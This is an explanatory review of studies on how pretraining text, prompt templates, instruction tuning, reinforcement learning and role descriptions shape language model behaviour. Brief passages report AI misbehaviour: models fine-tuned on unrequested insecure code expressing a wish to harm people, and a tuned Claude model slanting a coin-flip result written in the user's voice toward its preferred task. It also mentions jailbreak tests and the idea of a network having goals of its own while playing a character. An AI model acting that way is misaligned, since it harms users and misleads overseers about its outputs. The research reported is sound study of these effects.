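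A bad format doesn't change the model's weights, so training should be able to recover the ability. Liu and colleagues tested this by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three formats. Before training, the model averaged 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen-Math template and 33.1% with the bare question. After training on a suitable set of questions, all three versions averaged around 40%. Liu and colleagues say the templates destroy the model's ability to reason, and reinforcement learning then reconstructs it.

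The choice of training questions mattered most when the mismatch between the template and the model was worst. With the R1 template, training on narrow question sets led to a lower final score. With the Qwen-Math template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, which nearly doubled the model's accuracy even though its grade-school problems are far easier than the tests. This training probably taught the model to use what it already knew when the prompt had this format, since such easy problems can't have taught it much competition mathematics.

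The format used to test the base model therefore greatly affects how much reinforcement learning appears to achieve. Liu and colleagues' best 1.5B model, trained with the Qwen-Math template, averaged 42.1%, which is 17.9 points above the base model's score with the same template but only 9.0 points above its score on bare questions. Their 7B model reached 51.4%, and the corresponding gains were 24.9 and 13.2 points. For both sizes, removing the template from the base model's prompts produced about half of the apparent improvement without any training.

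Other researchers had found that Qwen's scores on MATH500 rose even when training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and concluded that the gains largely reflected the model getting used to the template. Its accuracy mostly returned to the level it had reached before training on questions without the template.

They trace the effect to a limit in the training algorithm, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% in either direction. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can hit the upper limit at 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops its probability from rising. Tokens that were already very likely therefore tend to become even more likely, whatever the reward. On MATH500, these tokens often belong to memorized answers.

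To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained the same model on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Random rewards had apparently helped on MATH500 by strengthening what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment varied the reward and the test problems but not the pretraining text, so the evidence linking the results to that text is still indirect.

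### Familiar wording as a stand-in for the training data

Earlier research tried to measure how familiar a prompt was to a base model, instead of guessing what its training text looked like. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested OPT and Bloom, two families of large base models from that year. When sorting news articles by topic, OPT 175B scored 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Gonen and colleagues suspected that prompts do better when similar wording is common in the training data.

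They first searched OPT's training data for the 108 prompts that they had for this task, but only nine appeared there word for word, too few to analyse. So they used perplexity instead:

perplexity = exp(L / T)

L is the pretraining loss on the prompt and T is its number of tokens. Perplexity is low when the model gives each token a high probability, which it tends to do for text like its training data. Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts for each task by hand and expanded them to around 100 or more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. They compared each prompt's perplexity with its results on about 1,000 examples.

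On the news task, OPT 175B's accuracy fell as perplexity rose, with a correlation of −0.77 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was −0.51 for sorting encyclopedia entries by topic and −0.30 for recognizing emotions. It was close to zero for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and slightly positive for film reviews and offensive tweets. The results were most consistent for translating single words, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine target languages.

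Choosing prompts by low perplexity helped only modestly. The three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points on OPT and 2.3 on Bloom, but on the news task Bloom scored 12.5 points lower with them. On average, the two models had 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts in common, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. Something other than a prompt's familiarity, as measured by perplexity, must account for much of the difference in accuracy between prompts.

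The translation task shows how hard it is to separate a prompt's familiarity from how clearly it indicates the expected answer. Prompts that put quotation marks around the words, as in *The word for "dog" in French is "*, had lower perplexity and worked better. Perhaps the pretraining data contained many sentences like this. But the open quotation mark also signals that a single French word should come next, which would help even if the rest of the sentence were unusual. Among prompts with quotation marks, the correlation between perplexity and performance weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

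Gonen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts but not the training data, so their results can't show that familiarity causes the better performance. They also compared only sensible English descriptions of each task, so their findings don't conflict with the coin experiments by Wenliang and colleagues, where the best of all possible prompts was often a sequence the source would rarely produce.

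### Changing the pretraining text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, did change the pretraining text. Like Xie and colleagues, they asked why few-shot prompts work when so little pretraining text looks like them. They suspected that base models learn from "parallel structures", pairs of phrases in the same passage with a similar pattern. A medical report might mention estimating "mortality rates again in 2015" and then say that "infant mortality in 2013" was 22.4 per 1,000. The second phrase repeats the form of the first with different content, much like the worked examples in a few-shot prompt.

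To find such pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues used the idea that practice on one phrase should help a model to predict another with the same pattern. They took a small GPT-2 model with weights w, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase to get new weights w′, and measured the change in its prediction of the later phrase:

α = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

In this formula, x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text just before it. A large α means a strong parallel. In practice, they trained on batches of earlier phrases to save computation. Some of the pairs they found had repeated words or similar grammar, and some shared a layout, such as a blank line followed by a year. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

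Chen and colleagues then replaced the final token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random one and continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the damaged text. As a control, they trained the same models on text with the same number of random replacements in random places. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a phrase, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Compared with training on clean text, breaking the parallel structures reduced few-shot accuracy, measured as the margin over chance, by an average of 51%, while random damage reduced it by 1.5%.

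Two further checks support the result. When Chen and colleagues trained the models directly on 128 examples of each task, the models previously trained on the damaged text did about as well as those trained on the control text (62.4% against 62.1% for the largest model). They could still learn the tasks, but had become worse at learning them from a prompt. The effect also went beyond simple repetition. Few-shot accuracy still fell by 38% when the researchers left pairs with the same last two tokens intact and broke only the other parallels.

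This is much better evidence of cause than any comparison of templates, since the control differed only in where the text was damaged. But its scope is narrower than the headline figure suggests. The loss was about 52% in the 345-million-parameter model but 37% to 38% in the two larger ones, and even the largest had only about 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Chen and colleagues also started from models that had already learned to follow examples, because training from scratch was too expensive. Placing random tokens where a pattern should continue may have trained these models to stop relying on patterns, which is different from never having seen any.

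The experiment explains why worked examples can work as a prompt at all, but not why one layout of those examples beats another, because Chen and colleagues changed the pretraining text but not the prompt format. To test the resemblance idea fully, researchers would have to change both. For instance, they could train one model on questions joined to answers and another on the same material as chat transcripts, then try both formats on each model.

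Liu and colleagues came close to this with Llama 3.2 3B, a base model that was weak at mathematics. They took a ready-made version from Hugging Face that already had extra pretraining on mathematical web text, and continued its pretraining on questions joined directly to their answers, as they suspected Qwen's developers had done. All three versions then went through reinforcement learning with the R1 template:

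| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Average before reinforcement learning (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With mathematical web text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With joined questions and answers added | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The last version started almost at zero, presumably because it was tested with the R1 template, and finished well ahead of the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored zero with that template while doing well on bare questions, so the Llama result looks like the same mismatch, this time produced on purpose. But the added text introduced both new mathematics and a new layout, and no other version received the same material in a different layout. Liu and colleagues also don't report this model's score on bare questions, and a high score would have been the most direct support for their explanation of Qwen's behaviour.

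## Experiments that add instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

To see what post-training changes, researchers compare a model before and after it. The comparison is fair only if the base model gets a good prompt, because a bare request may not cue it to do a task it is capable of.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters, to requests from OpenAI's customers. The judges preferred InstructGPT's answer about 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples before each request, to get it to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%. Tuning GPT-3 on the academic tasks in the FLAN and T0 collections, which were unlike the customers' requests, helped about as much as adding the worked examples.

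A better prompt might have closed more of the gap. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2024) got base models to follow instructions without training, using a carefully written prompt and a few example exchanges. To measure how many tokens tuning changes, they also checked whether the base model would have picked the same next token at each point in a good reply. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it would have done so 77.7% of the time. According to Hewitt's blog post about that paper, about 92% of the tokens were among the base model's top three. This method makes the base model look better than it is, because it always continues a reply that is already on track. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a small number of changes need not be simple. A weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong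 one 95% of the time, yet finding and correcting the other 5% could be very hard.

### Training on answers without the questions

Hewitt and colleagues took 1,030 pairs of requests and responses, deleted the requests, and trained two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on the responses alone. This "response tuning" can teach a model what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request. A judge model then compared each response-tuned model's answers with those of the same base model tuned on the full pairs, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 won 43.3% of the time and response-tuned OLMo won 43.7%, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Hewitt had expected response tuning to produce a nonsense model.

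A second measurement helps explain this. Given a request, base Llama 2 assigned the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model could therefore already match responses to requests, but it gave other kinds of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than any good response. In the Bayesian account, response tuning raises the weight on documents in which a reply follows, and the model has already learned during pretraining which reply fits.

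Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on the words in the chat markers. When they repeated the Llama 2 experiment with "A" and "B" in place of "user" and "assistant", response tuning still won 41.8% of the time. The markers seem to work mainly as signals the model learns in tuning, with their ordinary meaning adding little.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with four newer models and three datasets. After response tuning, human judges found 84% of the replies from Gemma 2 2B acceptable and 90% of those from Gemma 2 9B. An and colleagues suggest that models learn to match requests and responses from pretraining text such as question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. When they added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests, the models refused unsafe requests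 almost as often as models trained on request-response pairs.

Training on instruction-response pairs still helped when a request had several exact requirements. On a test that scores each requirement separately, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning, while Gemma 2 9B met 79% and 74%. In one example, the user wanted five physics questions, each followed by two keywords in brackets with a semicolon between them. The response-tuned model wrote reasonable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Paired training probably matters most for prompts of this kind, which include Raschka's example of a request for JSON with one exact key.

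### Training on poems, and three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model only needs to learn what a good general response looks like. They trained the same two models on narrow tasks whose outputs would be bad answers to most requests. The table shows how often each model beat its instruction-tuned counterpart.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
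| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| General responses without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but its detailed results give that figure for mathematics. A model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The model trained on chess games was the exception, and wrote chess games whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves.

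The mathematics model closely copied the style of its training data on similar problems. On most other requests it answered normally, but ended with four hash signs and a number, like every solution in its training data. Training on one kind of prompt can therefore have only a slight effect on a model's answers to other prompts.

Hewitt and colleagues then dropped training altogether and wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities:

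p(w|x) = p_base(w|x) · exp(s(w, x)) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far and s is the total score from the rules. The formula has the same form as the one for preference training, including the constant Z(x), but it uses hand-written scores for single tokens instead of a reward for the whole response. With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons.

| Rule | Scores | Win rate without this rule (%) |
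|---|---|---|
| End the reply sooner | The end token's score rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens | 10.4 |
| Avoid repetition | −1.5 for every token already used in the reply | 14.3 |
| Change 15 fixed tokens | For example, −4 for "<", −5 for "I", −6 for "should", +1 for "!" | 16.3 |

A score of −4 multiplies a token's weight by about 0.02. After 100 tokens, the end token has a score of 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400. None of the rules depends on what the user asked. They counter habits of base models, which tend to ramble, repeat the chat markers and refuse for no reason. Hewitt adds in a blog post that a base model often writes a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it.

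The rules show that a simple change can be enough to make a base model follow instructions, but Hewitt doubts that training on a single task teaches the same rules. Hewitt and colleagues also chose the scores by hand, and a 24% win rate against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples is modest. The base models may also have seen instruction data in pretraining. This is possible for Llama 2, whose pretraining data is not public. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include such data, and OLMo had similar results in the training experiments.

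These experiments explain why a user of a tuned model can usually write a plain request without imitating a document. The base model was already close to answering, and many kinds of training are enough to make it answer by default.

### Ninety tuned models from three base models

If tuning mainly changes the default, a tuned model given a plain instruction should do well on the same tasks as its base model given worked examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) tested this with 90 tuned models. They came from only three base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B), so the number mostly reflects different training set-ups and repeated runs. Each tuned model was trained on 20,000 examples, and the main set-up used 37 FLAN-style tasks.

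Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between the tuned models' scores and the scores of their base models when prompted with examples. The scores they list for Llama 2 13B on 21 tasks give a rank correlation of about 0.68. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tasks differ in difficulty, scoring method and the score expected from guessing, so almost any two competent models would show some correlation.

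The individual tasks are more informative:

| Task | In the tuning data? | Guessing (%) | Base model with examples (%) | Tuned model, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Yes | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Yes | 50 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | No | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | No | 20 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
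| Causal judgement | No | 50 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

The tuned model scored far higher on these two tasks from its training data. On six other tasks unrelated to the tuning data, the base model with examples scored slightly higher than the tuned model on five and 7 points higher on the sixth, GSM8K. On unfamiliar tasks, then, tuning mostly saved users from having to write examples.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also changed the wording around the SocialIQA questions. They asked ChatGPT to make the plain labels "Question" and "Options" more and more convoluted, over six levels. The last version begins "For your profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny". The scores for Llama 2 13B, in per cent, were:

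| Wording | Base model with examples | Tuned on instructions | Tuned to write its own examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Level 1 | 52.3 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Level 3 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 48.3 |
| Level 6 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 40.0 |

The base model lost 11 points at the first rewording, while the model tuned on ordinary instructions lost nothing until the third level. The model in the last column, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned to write two examples of the task before answering, lost 22 points in all, more than the base model. Tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less sensitive to wording.

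Bigoulaeva and colleagues take the shared decline as a sign that tuned and base models have the same underlying limits. The decline could also mean only that convoluted prompts are harder to follow. When they translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, every version fell to about the level of guessing. These wording tests all used one task and one base model.

### Reinforcement learning on models with known pretraining text

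The response-tuning and 90-model studies used base models that other organisations had pretrained, in most cases on undisclosed text. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Almost all of the models trained on general mathematical text and on a mixture of up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

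| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Form of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Simple Python code |
| OpenMathInstruct-1 | 1.8 million | Code in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose |

They joined each question directly to its solution without a chat template, as Liu and colleagues suspect Qwen's developers did. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it did not depend directly on the format.

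The models nonetheless settled on one format. The small model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's code before finishing its first pass through the training questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. The large model, pretrained on the same mixture, moved to prose, even though prose had been its least common format before reinforcement learning and less accurate than TinyGSM's code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in words, while the smaller one relied on simpler code. The large model also ended up more accurate.

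In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning moved the model to the format that was most accurate at the start, which was not always the most common one. One small model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct-1. It started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct-1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it moved to TinyGSM's. A model pretrained with eight copies started with similar shares, and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate. This model moved to the OpenMathInstruct-1 format instead and its overall accuracy fell, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of reinforcement learning.

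The reward formula from the theory section can explain part of this. If training could change only how often the model uses each format, and not its accuracy within a format, the odds of one format over another would change by a factor of exp(accuracy gap/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.001, a gap of 5 percentage points gives a factor of e⁵⁰, which would eliminate the less accurate format. At β = 0.01, the factor is e⁵, or about 150, and some of the weaker format could survive. Zhao and colleagues tried both values on the small model. At β = 0.01, the model kept some prose solutions and reached about the same accuracy as at β = 0.001.

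This simple version of the theory fails for the large model and for the mixture with eight copies, where a less accurate format became dominant. Accuracy within a format also changes during training, so the most accurate format at the start may not remain the most accurate. The result also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments used PPO. GRPO, a related algorithm, also led to a single format but was less stable. Expert iteration, which repeatedly retrains the original base model on correct solutions the model has generated, caused only a mild shift in formats and gave lower accuracy.

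The formats in *Echo Chamber* are answer formats, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt could bring back a suppressed format. The calculation suggests that this might be hard, because a prompt layout that multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 16, as in the earlier worked example, would make little difference after training had reduced those odds by a factor of e⁵⁰. If so, reinforcement learning may leave a model with abilities from pretraining that ordinary prompts no longer elicit.

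### Does post-training select abilities or add them?

Response tuning and the three rules suggest that post-training mostly selects among abilities the base model already has. Another argument for this view uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@64 is almost 100%. If training makes the model always solve one problem and never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@64 falls to 50%, because the model is more reliable overall but can solve fewer problems.

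Zhao and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the small model pretrained on all three datasets. During reinforcement learning its pass@1 rose, but its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in larger models, where base models overtook their reinforcement-trained versions once both had enough attempts.

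There is also evidence that training adds something. Zhao and colleagues took their large models, which had practised only on grade-school questions, and tested them on the much harder MATH-500:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct-1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
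| All three datasets | 33.4 | 43.8 |

In the mixed models, some of the gain could come from switching to a format that suits harder problems. This is less likely to explain the doubled score in the first row, because that model had seen only one set of solved problems. Training may still have made its solutions tidier. In a small model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought the code closer to the dataset's conventions, down to the type of quotation marks. On recent problems from AIME, a harder competition, the large models' pass@64 improved while their pass@1 barely changed, which is the opposite of what pure narrowing would produce.

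Pretraining still had the larger effect. The model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct-2 scored 33.4% before reinforcement learning, over three times what the TinyGSM model scored after reinforcement learning. The two models that started at 33.4% also gained more than twice as many points as the other two.

There is also some evidence that instruction tuning adds ability. On SNLI, Llama 2 13B did little better than guessing when prompted with examples, but scored 81% after tuning on the task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also varied how close the tuning data was to MNLI, a similar task on which the base model scored 41.5% with examples. The model scored 37.6% after tuning on text-generation tasks alone, and 51.2% when they added other language-understanding tasks, but none of the same type as MNLI. With MNLI itself in the tuning data, it scored 64.8%. The 51.2% score looks like selection,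 since the tuning data had no tasks of MNLI's type. The further rise to 64.8% looks more like learning the task, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not find the overall trend statistically significant.

How much post-training adds probably depends on how much of it there is and what it covers. This position is easier to defend than the strongest form of the selection view, that post-training adds nothing, which is almost impossible to prove or refute because nobody can try every prompt on a base model. A thousand general responses can hardly teach a model much about the world, so the success of response tuning must come largely from pretraining. Long reinforcement learning on difficult problems has far more chance to build new skills. The models in the response-tuning, 90-model and *Echo Chamber* experiments had at most 13 billion parameters and went through far less post-training than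 current leading models, so their results don't establish how much post-training adds today.

The best way to prompt for an ability depends on whether it comes from pretraining or post-training. A prompt that resembles the right kind of document may bring out an ability from pretraining, even without tuning. For an ability from post-training, the natural choice is the prompts used in that training.

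### When the chat template lowers the score

For a tuned model, those prompts normally include its chat template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, though, all six models that scored lower with the template had been through instruction tuning. Their accuracies on the 200 mathematics questions were:

| Model | Without template (%) | With template (%) |
|---|---|---|
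| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 |

The last two differences are four questions and one question, which could easily be chance. The first three are too large to be chance, but the test itself may explain them. The prompt asked for only the final answer in a box, the researchers had turned off the models' thinking mode, and the software cut off every reply after 50 tokens. A model that began by explaining its reasoning would often reach the limit before giving its answer and score zero.

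The usual cap of 50 output tokens penalized reasoning. Without the template, Qwen3-32B scored 5.6% on the hardest questions under that cap and 37.0% when it had 1,024 tokens. Tuning teaches chat models to explain their work, and the template is meant to trigger that behaviour, so it may have lowered scores by prompting explanations too long for the cap.

A larger comparison, on 10,000 questions, supports this explanation. With a chat template and a different wording of the request, Qwen3-8B left out the box in 91.2% of its replies, and its accuracy was 5.1%. When the researchers prefilled the start of the reply, every reply had a box and accuracy rose to 31.6%, close to the model's best result without a template, 33.7%. The model could solve these problems with the template, but its replies usually lacked the box that the test required.

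The position of the worked example may also matter. In the 200-question test, the example (which asked for 1 + 1) and the real question were part of the same prompt text. In the larger comparison, the researchers also tried presenting the example as an earlier exchange, with the question in a user message and the answer in an assistant message. Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% this way, compared with 34.8% for the prompt without a template. The layout may not account for the whole gain, because the wording and the scoring software also differed. Still, Qwen3-32B got its best result in the larger comparison with a template, even though it had the largest loss from a template in the 200-question test.

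Even without a template, the solved example helped some of these tuned models. The original prompt told them to put the answer in a box and showed a box containing the word "ANSWER". Qwen3-8B copied that placeholder in 43.8% of its replies. Adding the solved example almost eliminated the copying and raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%. Qwen2.5-3B had almost never produced a box, and the example raised its accuracy from 0.1% to 22.6%. LLaMA-3.2-3B had already used the box correctly in most replies, and the example made no difference to its score. A worked example can therefore help a tuned model a great deal, mainly by showing the form of the answer when the instruction alone doesn't convey it.

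## Experiments with role descriptions

The line "You are a physicist" contains no physics, so it can only change which of the model's possible answers is most likely. For a base model, the line is evidence about who is writing. If physicists answer physics questions better than other people in the pretraining text, a shift towards their writing should make a correct answer more likely. A tuned model already answers as a knowledgeable assistant, and the role description modifies that character.

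An example with invented numbers shows why this difference matters. Suppose an informed writer answers a question correctly 80% of the time and an uninformed one 40%. A base model that gives each writer half the weight is right 60% of the time, and a role that moves all the weight to the informed writer adds 20 points. If tuning has moved 95% of the weight to the informed writer, the model starts at 78% and the same role adds only 2 points. A role that moves all the weight to the uninformed writer would lower the tuned model's accuracy by 38 points. On this account, expert roles should do little for a tuned model's accuracy, but roles that imply ignorance could lower it substantially.

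### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop the idea of a default character. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly deal with this character. They credit the idea to earlier writers and contribute the name and a collection of the evidence.

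Under this account, we can predict what training on a response will do by asking what sort of character would respond that way to the request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. This explains a strange result from earlier experiments, in which models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips in insecure code unasked may be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits the rule because someone who writes it on request is only following instructions.

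Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Other work found directions for traits such as flattery and malice, and both system prompts and training can move a model along them. A role description may therefore act on some of the same internal mechanisms as post-training, though its effect lasts only while it is in the prompt.

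The Assistant also depends on the chat template. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a data file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

The Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turn. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and a harmful one that it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result. In 88% of cases the model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task, and in 1% it wrote the other outcome. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. The tuned model was writing the user's words, so the result is hard to explain if tuning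 changed only how the model plays the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from all of a model's goal-directed behaviour coming from the character it simulates to the network having goals of its own and only playing the character. They think much heavier post-training could weaken the account, although they did not notice this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would bias the evidence from model internals towards their account.

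The account is also hard to refute. When a model contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is trying and failing to portray a consistent character. Almost any odd behaviour could fit that description, just as almost any result can fit a theory with unobservable document types. Even if the account is right, it gives no reason to expect an expert role to raise accuracy by much, because a model can't portray knowledge it doesn't have.

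### What a role changed inside one model

A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced the effect of a role on a single answer. The system prompt told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and should answer directly. When asked for the square root of 27, the model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no system prompt, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

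The researcher used an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contribute to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to match a recognizable concept. The graph led from "preschool student" to young children in general, then to playing the part of a child, and then to features that promote "I don't know". Tripling the strength of the first of the child features also changed other answers. For example, the model gave its age as five, when it would normally have answered that it was an AI.

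The difficulty of the question also mattered. A feature for problems that can't easily be solved was active for the square root of 27, regardless of the model's role, but inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered when playing a preschooler. Strengthening the feature on that easier question made the model more likely to refuse in the preschooler role.

The role therefore suppressed an answer that the model could still give. The experiment tested only one question on one model, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. It also doesn't show that a role can improve an answer, since the graduate student's answer was no better than the default.

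### PRISM: do roles help with what tuning taught?

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) claims that roles help with behaviour learned in tuning, such as tone, format and refusals, but hurt the recall of knowledge from pretraining.

The team at the University of Southern California tested six models. Three were ordinary tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one was the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and two were small reasoning models trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1. Of the twelve roles tested, eight were experts matched to types of task, such as writing, mathematics and coding, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each role came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to a description of about 150 tokens.

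On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that a judge model rates from 1 to 10, the long expert roles raised the ratings for extracting information (by 0.65), science and engineering (0.60) and reasoning (0.40). Ratings for writing and roleplay also rose, but ratings for coding fell by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. On JailbreakBench, a test of attempts to get around a model's safety training, the long safety monitor role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

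Hu and colleagues suggest that a role activates an "instruction-following mode" that interferes with recall. This would explain why longer role descriptions lowered MMLU scores more and brought larger gains elsewhere.

The headline figures appear to come mainly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores in the full results are similar. Those results cover five models and compare each model's default prompt with the role chosen for each type of task:

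| Model | MMLU, default (%) | MMLU, role (%) | Mean rating, default | Mean rating, role | Refusals, default (%) | Refusals, role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 7.56 | 7.53 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 8.74 | 7.16 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 7.23 | 7.46 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 6.51 | 6.73 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

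MMLU accuracy fell in every model, which supports half of the claim. The other half, that roles help with skills such as writing and extraction, does not hold for Mistral, whose ratings fell in all eight categories. Its writing rating dropped from 8.05 to 7.45 and its extraction rating from 8.98 to 6.25.

The MMLU result has problems too, because Hu and colleagues had no matching expert for two of the test's four subject groups, social sciences and "other", and used the helpful assistant role for both. In the full results for Qwen2.5-7B, these two groups account for the entire fall in accuracy. The model's accuracy on science and humanities questions was the same with expert roles as without them.

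With a helpful role, Llama's accuracy on social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. With the same role, it scored 68.0% on the "other" group. Hu and colleagues counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. A model that favoured one letter regardless of the question would score close to 21.8%, so the role may have disturbed the choice of letter without affecting what the model knew. The roles also replaced the default system prompt. Llama lost 4.4 points on MMLU when the system prompt was empty, so some of its loss with the roles may come from removing the familiar text.

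The ratings are weak evidence for differences between types of task, because each category has only ten conversations. A change of 0.1 in mathematics is well within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues also found that a model scoring one answer at a time can favour longer answers. When Mistral graded its own work this way, it preferred the answers it wrote in the role of a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons, but that role lowered the separate judge's rating for mathematics from 9.05 to 6.10. They changed the method for self-grading, but the MT-Bench ratings still come from a judge, albeit a stronger one, scoring one answer at a time.

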